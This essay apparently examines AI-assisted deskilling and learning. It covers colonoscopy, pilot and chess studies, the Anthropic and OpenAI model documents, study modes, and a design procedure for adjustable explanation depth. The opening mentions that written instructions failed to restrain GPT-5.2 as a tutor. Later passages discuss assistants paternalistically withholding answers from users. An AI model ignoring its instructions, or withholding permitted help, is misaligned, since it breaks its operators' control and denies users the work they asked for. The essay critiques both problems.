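Nobody has shown that the software teaches anything. Kadir ran 120 scripted projects through it, and all 3,990 checks came out as specified. For example, the coach was unavailable when it was supposed to be, and the learner's earlier work stayed hidden. The runs involved no people, and the coach's replies were fixed text. The coach's restraint depends on written instructions, similar to those that failed to restrain GPT-5.2. The software also can't stop a learner from secretly opening another chatbot during the final scenario, as some people did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

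Firms with experienced staff could give the AI's suggestions to the mentor instead of the learner. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which human tutors of schoolchildren received AI suggestions as they taught. These tutors' students were more likely to master the topics, especially if the tutor had initially low ratings. The tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. A senior analyst could use similar suggestions while helping a colleague and could also see when the colleague had no time for a lesson.

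Software that gives hints directly to the user needs another way to find that out. If the regional figures are due in ten minutes, a hint about dollar signs will probably send the analyst to a different chatbot. The assistant could give her the formula immediately and save the sheet with months in rows for the next morning. She would lose the benefit of trying before getting help, but would still have to show that she could write the next formula alone.

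## Keeping the skills that experienced workers already have

The analyst who needed hints about dollar signs had never learned how references work. Her manager may be losing a skill he already had. Suppose he reconciled regional sales with the invoices himself for ten years, and an assistant has done it for him for the past two. When the assistant is down one month, he can still explain why the two totals should agree, but he spends a whole day on a mismatch he would once have found in an hour.

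The manager has lost a skill, whereas the developers who scored badly on the Trio quiz had failed to gain one. A novice learns something new from an explanation, but the manager already knows most of what it contains. It might help him rebuild a step he has forgotten, but it won't bring back his speed or his habit of looking closely at the figures, because those come from practice. The main studies of deskilling didn't test explanations as a remedy, so we largely have to infer how much they help experienced people.

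### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors continued to work both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three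 months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

Adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, though the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The rate dropped at all four centres. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations, which was still lower than their rate before they had the system. Comparing only the days with and without AI would have suggested that it improved detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials of these systems have exaggerated the benefit in this way. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

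### What else changed that winter

No group of doctors in the study carried on without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. New technology also tends to bring workflow changes, which the study didn't measure.

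The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. But they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

Chance may also have played a part, because detection fell most where it had been highest. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, whose smaller fall could be chance. If the women's rate had held steady, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. An unusually good three-month period is often followed by an ordinary one whatever happens in between, which statisticians call regression to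 the mean. Budzyń and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for the large falls at the two best centres.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suspect that doctors who regularly have AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but the remedy for a habit would differ, because a doctor who has begun to wait for the AI's marker doesn't need to be taught what an adenoma looks like.

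In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder reading, which they call skill reallocation. If the AI reliably spots growths, doctors may focus more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. That becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is off or wrong. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that the study didn't count sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of growth. The Polish researchers agree in their reply that the loss could be larger for these, since finding them takes more mental effort. They call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

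### Doctors in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures in the table count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

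| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain at the end is misleading, because the three with the lowest rates at the start did few of the last examinations. The gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. For the experienced doctors, the final rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent, given the margin of error, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, if detection gets worse while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and recovers once the AI is removed.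 It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI. It didn't improve their detection even while it was on, so perhaps they paid it little attention.

A Japanese hospital had an arrangement more like the Polish one, with AI in half of its examination rooms and doctors who worked in both kinds of room. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and co-authors report that detection without AI didn't decline over three years, and that doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss, and the study had no doctors who never used AI. The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of the patients examined without AI and 0.7 percent of those examined with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East*,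 the researchers attribute this gap mainly to differences they had not measured.

The Polish result is therefore a serious warning, but a hospital can't use it to predict how much skill its doctors will lose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Even so, in a survey of American health workers reported by Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Managers should take that concern seriously, but the survey didn't measure anyone's skill.

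### Pilots who could still fly the plane

Airlines have used automation for much longer than hospitals. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was.

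Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers now do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots had kept their manual flying skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. A copilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

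The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised with all the relevant aids off. Flying the arrival by hand, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 assignments and from the assigned altitude five times. The autopilot never strayed from the course and strayed from the altitude once, but the difference could be due to chance. The pilots had more trouble controlling their speed in the climb after an abandoned landing, but mainly when some of the automation was still on.

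The pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight computer, and only one avoided a significant error. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to tune the radio beacons and fly to one. They made their mistakes later, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

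The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked it against the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

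Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to use automation, so the researchers inferred the loss of skill from what the pilots recalled of their training. All 16 remembered thorough practice in navigating by radio beacons, so forgetting is the most likely explanation for that skill. Only 13 remembered thorough practice in diagnosing strange instrument readings, so a few may never have learned to do it properly.

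About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. If so, people who supervise an AI could keep their skills by watching attentively, which takes less effort than doing the work. But the study had only 16 pilots and no random assignment, so it is just as possible that people who concentrate well also navigate well. The researchers also doubt how well anyone can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

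### Which skills fade fastest

Research on training outside aviation has found a similar pattern. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis, found that people lost the most skill in tasks that demand some thought and little physical effort, and the least in physical tasks that demand little thought. Skills faded more the longer people went without using them, and more in tasks with a definite beginning and end, such as a sequence of checks, than in continuous ones such as steering. Most of the older studies covered short gaps in practice, as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) points out, so they are a poor guide to how much skill remains after years without practice.

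Most office work is the vulnerable kind. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The manager with the mismatched totals should likewise expect to keep his typing skill and his familiarity with the spreadsheet program, but to forget the order of the year-end steps and get worse at guessing where an error is.

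### A month of judging the news with AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied 67 adults who judged news in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants decided whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

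The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On the new items, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. But the study had no comparison group. People who never used the chatbot might have got worse too, if the later items were harder or they had grown tired of the task.

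The size of the loss also depends on when it is measured. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the steeper fall in accuracy after people used it. If so, the people in this study were like the Polish doctors, who did worse alone while AI was still part of their routine, and neither group necessarily forgot anything. Trattner also cites an experiment by Karny and co-authors on fast-changing decisions, in which AI helped people at the time and left no detectable harm afterwards.

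### A maintenance routine and its costs

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A firm can still build a sensible routine from what is known, as long as it tests whether the routine works.

A plan to maintain skills should begin with a short list of which ones to keep, which might take an afternoon to make. Each skill on it should be worth the effort of maintaining, and those that fade fastest need attention first. For the manager, these are finding the cause of a mismatch and remembering the year-end sequence. The evidence for putting such skills ahead of manual ones is fairly consistent, though it comes mostly from flying and training courses.

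The next step is to schedule work without the assistant. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation, and Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice for pilots. The evidence that this works is limited. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if AI did cause the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instruments coped no better with the failures than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults.

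Turning the assistant off is therefore probably not enough. The manager needs mismatches whose causes he hasn't seen before, and he needs to find out afterwards whether he was right. An hour of practice a month is about 0.6 percent of his working time. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) summarises research on memory that favours spreading those hours over the year. Using old cases avoids most of the risk to live work, which could be considerable in a hospital. If the three-point difference between days with and without AI in Poland is real, unaided practice on patients would mean missing adenomas in about three more people per hundred, which practice on recordings would avoid.

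Between these sessions, the manager can write down his own judgement before he sees the assistant's. He might write "northern region, probably a late invoice", for example. People rely heavily on advice they see before forming their own judgement. In experiments that Trattner cites, correct AI advice improved accuracy by about 25 points, while wrong advice lowered it by about 15. Deciding first reduces that harm, but whether it preserves skill is an open question, and it produced no measurable learning in the experiment with pictures of meals.

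Trattner's theory offers a reason to try it anyway. In this theory, people keep the ability to judge mainly by making checks themselves, whatever prompts them to check. An assistant that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check, so the task has to require it. People can easily guess a bare "correct" or "incorrect" or copy it from the assistant, so Trattner would ask for something the assistant's verdict doesn't contain, such as which change in the evidence would reverse it. For example, the manager might have to say which invoice would make the totals agree if it turned out to be a duplicate. So far Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations.

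If the manager needs ten minutes to judge something the assistant does in seconds, judging first every time would use up most of the time the assistant saves. Judging first in one case in ten, chosen at random, would take much less time and still leave a record of how often he is right. That record isn't a pure measure of unaided skill, though, because people may try less hard when they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

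For that reason the firm also needs to test workers without the assistant. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. One person's ordinary work rarely includes enough cases for this. To detect a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent with 80 percent power, a hospital would need about 820 examinations by the same doctor in each period, and the Polish doctors averaged about 40. A fixed set of recorded cases with known answers is far more efficient, because every case can contain something to find. The hospital or firm needs several sets of equal difficulty, and preparing them is probably the largest expense of the routine.

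Nobody knows the best interval between tests. Mengelkoch and co-authors found clear losses after four months without any flying, and American rules let pilots go six months before they lose the right to fly by instruments. A firm could start with a test every four months and lengthen the gap for people whose scores don't drop.

If the manager does badly, his answers should show what kind of help he needs. He needs more cases to practise on if he looks in the right places but takes all morning. If he no longer sees why an invoice dated 31 January can belong to February's sales, he should get an explanation before practising further.

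## Letting users choose how deeply to engage

The manager may not want the practice cases or the explanation. He might be moving to another department in the spring and prefer to spend the hour handing over his accounts. An assistant could detect that he has become slower at finding mismatches, but that wouldn't show whether the skill is still worth his time.

The user could take the finished reconciliation, read why the two totals differed, or look for the cause himself. These options differ in depth of engagement, which is how much of the reasoning behind a task the user chooses to follow or do. The designer has to decide how much of that choice to leave to the user.

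### Why people should choose for themselves

People usually know things about their work that an assistant doesn't, such as when the report is due, whether the task will come up again and whether a colleague will soon take it over. They also can't learn everything. An analyst who made twenty requests a day and got a ten-minute lesson with each would spend more than three hours a day on lessons. She has to skip most of them, and she can usually choose which ones to take better than the assistant can.

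At 240 words a minute, a user takes 50 seconds to read a 200-word explanation, so reading twenty a day takes almost 17 minutes. She can skip them, but then she has to search each reply for the part she asked for.

Unrequested teaching also raises a moral objection, because it can be paternalistic, interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. If a senior accountant asks for a spreadsheet formula, adding a lesson on cell references is mildly paternalistic, because she can ignore it, though she may feel that the assistant takes her for a beginner. Withholding the formula until she answers a question is more paternalistic. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic says that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

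People also need different things from an explanation. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI at work, including six doctors whose software flagged findings or suggested diagnoses. Experts wanted brief signals to quickly support or challenge a judgment they had already formed, and found more detail a hindrance. Less experienced doctors needed fuller reasons to help them learn to think through a case, but the software gave everyone the same thing. One young physician recalled that the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she developed her judgment in other ways and learned to use the tools later.

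This is evidence about what a few people want. Nobody timed the experts or tested what the trainees had learned, though the pattern fits the expertise reversal effect. The interviews also suggest that explanations for experts need different content as well as fewer words. A radiologist wanted a warning when something about a scan, such as slice thickness, made the software likely to miss a bleed, but a trainee might not know how to use that warning.

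### Why choice alone may not be enough

People can choose badly if they misjudge how much they are learning. The Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse on the exam without noticing, so they had no reason to ask for a different kind of help.

What people want now may also differ from what they would endorse later. Some of the developers who learned the Trio library wished afterwards that they had paid more attention to how it worked. But they were no longer under time pressure when they said so, and someone who reads every explanation may later regret missing a deadline. Hindsight is useful evidence of what someone values, but it shouldn't automatically take priority over what they wanted at the time.

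A third difficulty is temptation, which can affect even people who judge their learning correctly. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who can choose a short project with an immediate reward or a longer one with a larger reward later. AI helps her succeed with little skill but prevents her from learning by doing. If quick rewards are tempting and self-control takes effort, AI can leave her worse off even if she never uses it. Without that temptation, she could normally ignore the extra option and be no worse off. Removing AI isn't always better in the model, since under some conditions AI leads her to acquire more skill.

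Designers can't avoid influencing how deeply users choose to engage, because an assistant has to reply in some way before the user has expressed a preference, and many people never change a default setting.

### Chess players with a help button

The best test of free access to help is a 12-week chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. They recruited 216 chess club members, each with at least a year of training, who practised at home. About half were 18 or younger, as Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

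In Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess program on the same training app. The app automatically showed players an alert when a decision was important, but the alert didn't include advice on what to do. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button they could click at any time for more help, including the best next move.

After 12 weeks, players with only the automatic tips had improved by 64 percent and those with the button by 30 percent, according to Poulidis's account in INSEAD Knowledge, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The difference remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks later. During training, the players with the button did better at first, but the others eventually caught up despite having less help.

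Players with the button asked for help about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 by the last. They knew this was bad for them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many also said that using the button made training less rewarding, and players with the button completed 24 percent fewer games than the other group.

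Less practice explains part of the gap. If improvement had been proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would have reduced a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent. The remaining 19 points of the gap suggest that players also learned less from each game. The losses came mainly from requests on positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, while asking about very easy or very hard positions did little harm. This finding is less certain than the main result because players chose when to ask.

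The button reduced improvement less among more motivated players, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even they improved less with it than without it. Greater skill did not reduce this loss, so an employer can't assume that experienced staff will use an answer button sparingly.

### What the chess result means for autonomy

The experiment is strong evidence against giving learners an answer button, but weaker evidence against choice in general, because the button gave players a different kind of help as well as control over its timing. We don't know what would have happened if the button had offered only hints, or if the app had revealed the best move automatically. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment doesn't show how either would have compared with players who had none.

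The chess players had joined to improve, and nobody needed the result of a training game, so restricting the button would have helped them do what they already wanted. But the analyst's regional figures have to go out whether or not she learns anything, and she may not want to learn about formulas. Withholding answers from her because of the chess result would replace her goal with someone else's.

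Poulidis recommends that educational systems decide when to help, instead of giving users unlimited control. This is easier in chess than in an office, because a chess program can calculate the best move and estimate how serious a mistake would be, while an assistant can seldom determine whether a spreadsheet problem is within the analyst's ability. The language models that monitored a simulated student mostly intervened too early. Hamsa Bastani suggests limiting requests or delaying help by perhaps 30 seconds, but the students in Berlin who had to wait ten minutes for their tutor did no better as a result.

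People could also choose before they are tempted. A player could turn the button off at the start of a session, when her wish to improve is strongest and no difficult position is on the board. The choice would still be hers, and she wouldn't have to resist the button on every move. The chess experiment didn't test this.

In a physics experiment, high achievers did better when they could choose when to use AI help. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week studies with 387 students in total. In the first, students had to use an AI system that recommended exercises. Low achievers who received hints from it improved by 0.67 SD, but high achievers learned no more and became worse at regulating their own study (−0.48 SD). In the second, students could ask for AI feedback when they wanted it, and high achievers gained 0.38 SD.

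These results suggest that compulsory help suits weaker students and free choice suits stronger ones. However, the researchers tested compulsion and choice in separate experiments, and the first had only 121 students, split by both achievement and type of help. The chess players' experience also shows that strong performers don't always choose well. Whether help is compulsory may matter less than whether it leaves people something to work out.

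### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Two of the largest AI developers have published positions on paternalism. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses the document in training. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who needs some code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

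This standard is easy to apply in some cases. The analyst would probably endorse leaving her yearly chart to an assistant, and many of the chess players reflected on how often they clicked the button and disapproved. The formula for the monthly figures is much harder. The analyst's answer may depend on how long she will stay in the job and how often the assistant will be wrong, and she may never have considered either. An assistant can't settle this by imagining what she would think, but it could ask her once, when she has no deadline, whether she wants to be able to write these formulas herself.

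OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of the five values that now organise the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These aims can conflict, since a compulsory lesson might help the analyst understand her spreadsheet but go against her choice to do something else.

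The new text gives some guidance on such conflicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. The model may point out something the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email.

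Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The email example is fairly easy, since a single remark before sending could prevent a mistake the user can't undo. Dependence, though, builds up over many requests that are each reasonable. When the analyst asks for the same kind of formula for the fifth month in a row, the assistant has no single bad decision to warn her about. It could mention the pattern and offer to show her the rule, then accept her answer.

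The two companies would probably approve of much the same reply to her. Anthropic gives Claude somewhat more room to act on what it infers about a person's interests, though Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. OpenAI puts more emphasis on raising the matter and letting the user decide.

Neither document reliably describes what a product does. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match their intentions. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI also says that its current models don't fully reflect the revised Spec. A buyer should therefore try an assistant on real requests from staff, including some that mention a deadline and others that mention a wish to learn.

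### Study modes

Developers have also built separate modes for learning. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides users step by step and checks their understanding. Google and Anthropic introduced similar modes the same year, Guided Learning for Gemini and learning mode for Claude. OpenAI built study mode by giving its ordinary models written instructions, and it says in *Introducing study mode* that it plans to train the behaviour into its main models later.

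OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15 percent higher than those who used Google Search and YouTube without AI summaries. In neuroscience, where some students lost study time to technical problems, scores showed no distinguishable difference. Students used study mode to varying degrees, and the results include everyone who had access.

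This is some evidence that study mode can beat web searching. It doesn't show whether people learn more in study mode than with ChatGPT's normal answers, because no group used the normal answers. An employer who already pays for ChatGPT would need that comparison.

OpenAI is now developing its own measures to track learning over longer periods. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that invents a measure to show that its product works. The suspicion is reasonable, but the mixed results above came from ordinary exam scores. Tracking people for longer is also a good idea if someone independent can check the measures.

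It is harder to judge how many people turn study mode on. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) estimates that people use ChatGPT to test themselves in as many as 70 million conversations a week, and that 58 percent of these include the learner's own attempt. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* puts the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion, which makes at most about one self-testing conversation a week for every 17 users. These figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, not study mode alone. OpenAI also concedes that it can't distinguish useful practice from a search for quick answers in its wider data on homework.

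Earlier educational software gives reason to expect that few people will use an optional learning mode. *AI at School* describes a "five percent problem", in which only about 5 percent of students in studies of such tools used them as recommended and got the intended benefit. These students often came from richer families or already did well. A mode that people have to find and switch on may similarly attract mostly those who would have asked good questions anyway.

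OpenAI makes part of this choice for minors. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 it has automatically placed users it believes to be under 18 in a version of ChatGPT designed partly to help them learn and think critically. This is a poor model for a workplace, because most people accept more paternalism towards teenagers than towards working adults.

### A procedure for adjustable depth

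An assistant for adults at work can start from what the user asked for and make it easy to go further. A designer could build it in six steps:

1. Read the stated goal. "I need this by ten" and "I want to do this myself next time" call for different replies. If the user gives no goal, take the request at face value.
2. Give the answer first, unless the user has asked to work it out.
3. Add one sentence on the cause.
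4. Offer more on request, with a specific offer such as "I can show you what each dollar sign locks".
5. Remember the preference, separately for each skill.
6. Let the user see the preference and change it in plain words, either for good or for one task.

The reason for the second step is that the default should suit most requests, and most requests at work aren't requests to learn. In the experiment with pictures of meals, people learned nothing measurable from an explanation that came with an answer. The sentence on the cause probably won't teach much either, but it gives the user something to check the answer against and shows a beginner what there is to ask about. Fifteen words take about four seconds to read, so twenty such sentences a day take a little over a minute.

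The fifth step treats each skill separately because few people are experts in everything. An accountant with thirty years' experience may want one-line replies about tax and patient explanations of Python. An assistant with memory also has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary ones. If the analyst writes "just the formula" on a hectic Friday, the assistant should give her the formula and return to her usual setting on Monday. Mowshowitz notes that the revised Model Spec similarly tells models to use a person's history without generalising too far from it or overriding the details of a new request.

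The table applies the procedure to three people who send the same request: "February's shares add up to 112 percent. Fix it."

| User | What the assistant knows | First reply | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried expert | The report is due in ten minutes | `=D2/D$10`, and "The old formula still divided by January's total." | Nothing unless she asks |
| Trainee | She started last month and hasn't stated a goal | The same formula and sentence, plus two lines on what each dollar sign locks | An offer of a similar sheet to try alone |
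| Person who wants to learn | She has said she wants to fix these herself | "Which month's total does the formula in E2 divide by?" | Graded hints, then a new problem on another day |

The sentence on the cause gives the expert the brief signal that the doctors in the interviews asked for. She can see at once whether it is right. If the March column has the same fault, the assistant should mention that too. Askell and colleagues give a similar example, in which Claude points out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them.

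The trainee is the hardest case of the three. She needs more explanation than the expert but may not know it, and once she has the formula she can ignore the rest. She can also decline the offer of a practice sheet, and if the chess players are any guide, she often will. The assistant shouldn't respond by hiding the formula. If she needs the skill for her job, her manager should tell her so and give her time to practise.

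If a user wants to learn, the assistant can propose terms in advance, such as "For formulas with references, I'll give you hints until you tell me you're out of time." She then has to make an exception deliberately, instead of seeing an answer button whenever a task gets difficult. If she runs out of time, the assistant gives her the formula immediately and returns to hints on the next task. This arrangement follows from the chess result, but nobody has shown that it works. A firm that adopts it should compare it with ordinary hints by testing users without the assistant.

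### Signs of a bad setting

Users often tell the assistant when it explains too much, by typing "just the answer" or adding "no explanation" to every request. A designer can count these messages and check whether they come from people who have done the task many times before. A few are harmless, but if the same person has to repeat the instruction every day, the assistant's memory for user preferences isn't working.

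Other signs of withheld answers are that people rephrase the same request three times, claim a deadline they don't have, or stop using the assistant on the tasks where it gives hints. When people stop using it, the change can look like success because requests for answers go down, so the firm should ask a few people where they now get their formulas.

A firm can easily overlook that a setting is hard to find, because nobody complains about it. Suppose 3 of 300 employees change the depth of explanation in the first three months. The other 297 may be content, or they may not know the setting exists. The firm can ask twenty of them to make the assistant explain more, and time them. If most of them can't do it within a minute, the firm can't infer what its staff want from how few changed the setting.

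Users can also be happy with an assistant while becoming more dependent on it. In the chess experiment, the warning sign was that requests per game doubled. A firm could track how often people ask for help with tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Poulidis also suggests watching whether learners keep practising, since the players with the button played fewer games. More requests may only mean that people have found new uses for the assistant, so the firm still needs to test them without it to know whether they have lost any skill.

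### When an employer may set the depth

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a business that deploys their models limit what its users can change. Under Anthropic's constitution, the business can stop users from altering Claude's behaviour, and Claude should generally follow a restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within limits it sets, and lets users direct the model within limits the developers set. An employer can therefore require the model to give hints, or forbid it from giving explanations at all.

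The objection to paternalism is weaker when the employer is protecting someone else. A hospital that requires its doctors to examine some recordings without AI is mainly protecting patients, who would suffer if the doctors could no longer spot a growth. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who approves code for a payment system, but not to an analyst whose employer thinks struggling with formulas builds character.

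An employer can also reasonably set the depth of engagement during paid training, because learning is then the task. Outside training, it should do so only for the few skills it has decided to keep, and it should tell staff which skills those are and why. It also has to pay for the extra time. If the assistant takes longer to give answers but the analyst's deadlines stay the same, she will have to work through lunch or use another chatbot.

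Staff may work around a rule that suits only the employer. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, a crew member at a chain said that workers followed an automated scheduling system for a while after each visit from someone checking that they used it, then went back to doing what they preferred. That system assigned work and did not teach, but staff could easily treat compulsory hints the same way.

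There should also be a lower limit on explanation. The interviews included five bank employees whose software approved or refused loans. Customers wanted to know why, and the employees often couldn't tell them. One wanted to know "which levers" would turn a refusal into an approval. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for decisions they no longer make. An employer who restricts the assistant to bare answers creates the same problem for anyone who has to defend those answers. The analyst who signs the regional figures must be able to find out how the assistant calculated them, whatever setting her employer prefers.

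A reasonable policy for her first three months might require hints only on cell references and give her two paid hours a week to practice. She could lift the requirement whenever figures were due within the hour. Once she passed an unaided test, the employer would give her back control of the setting, and she could then choose one-line answers.
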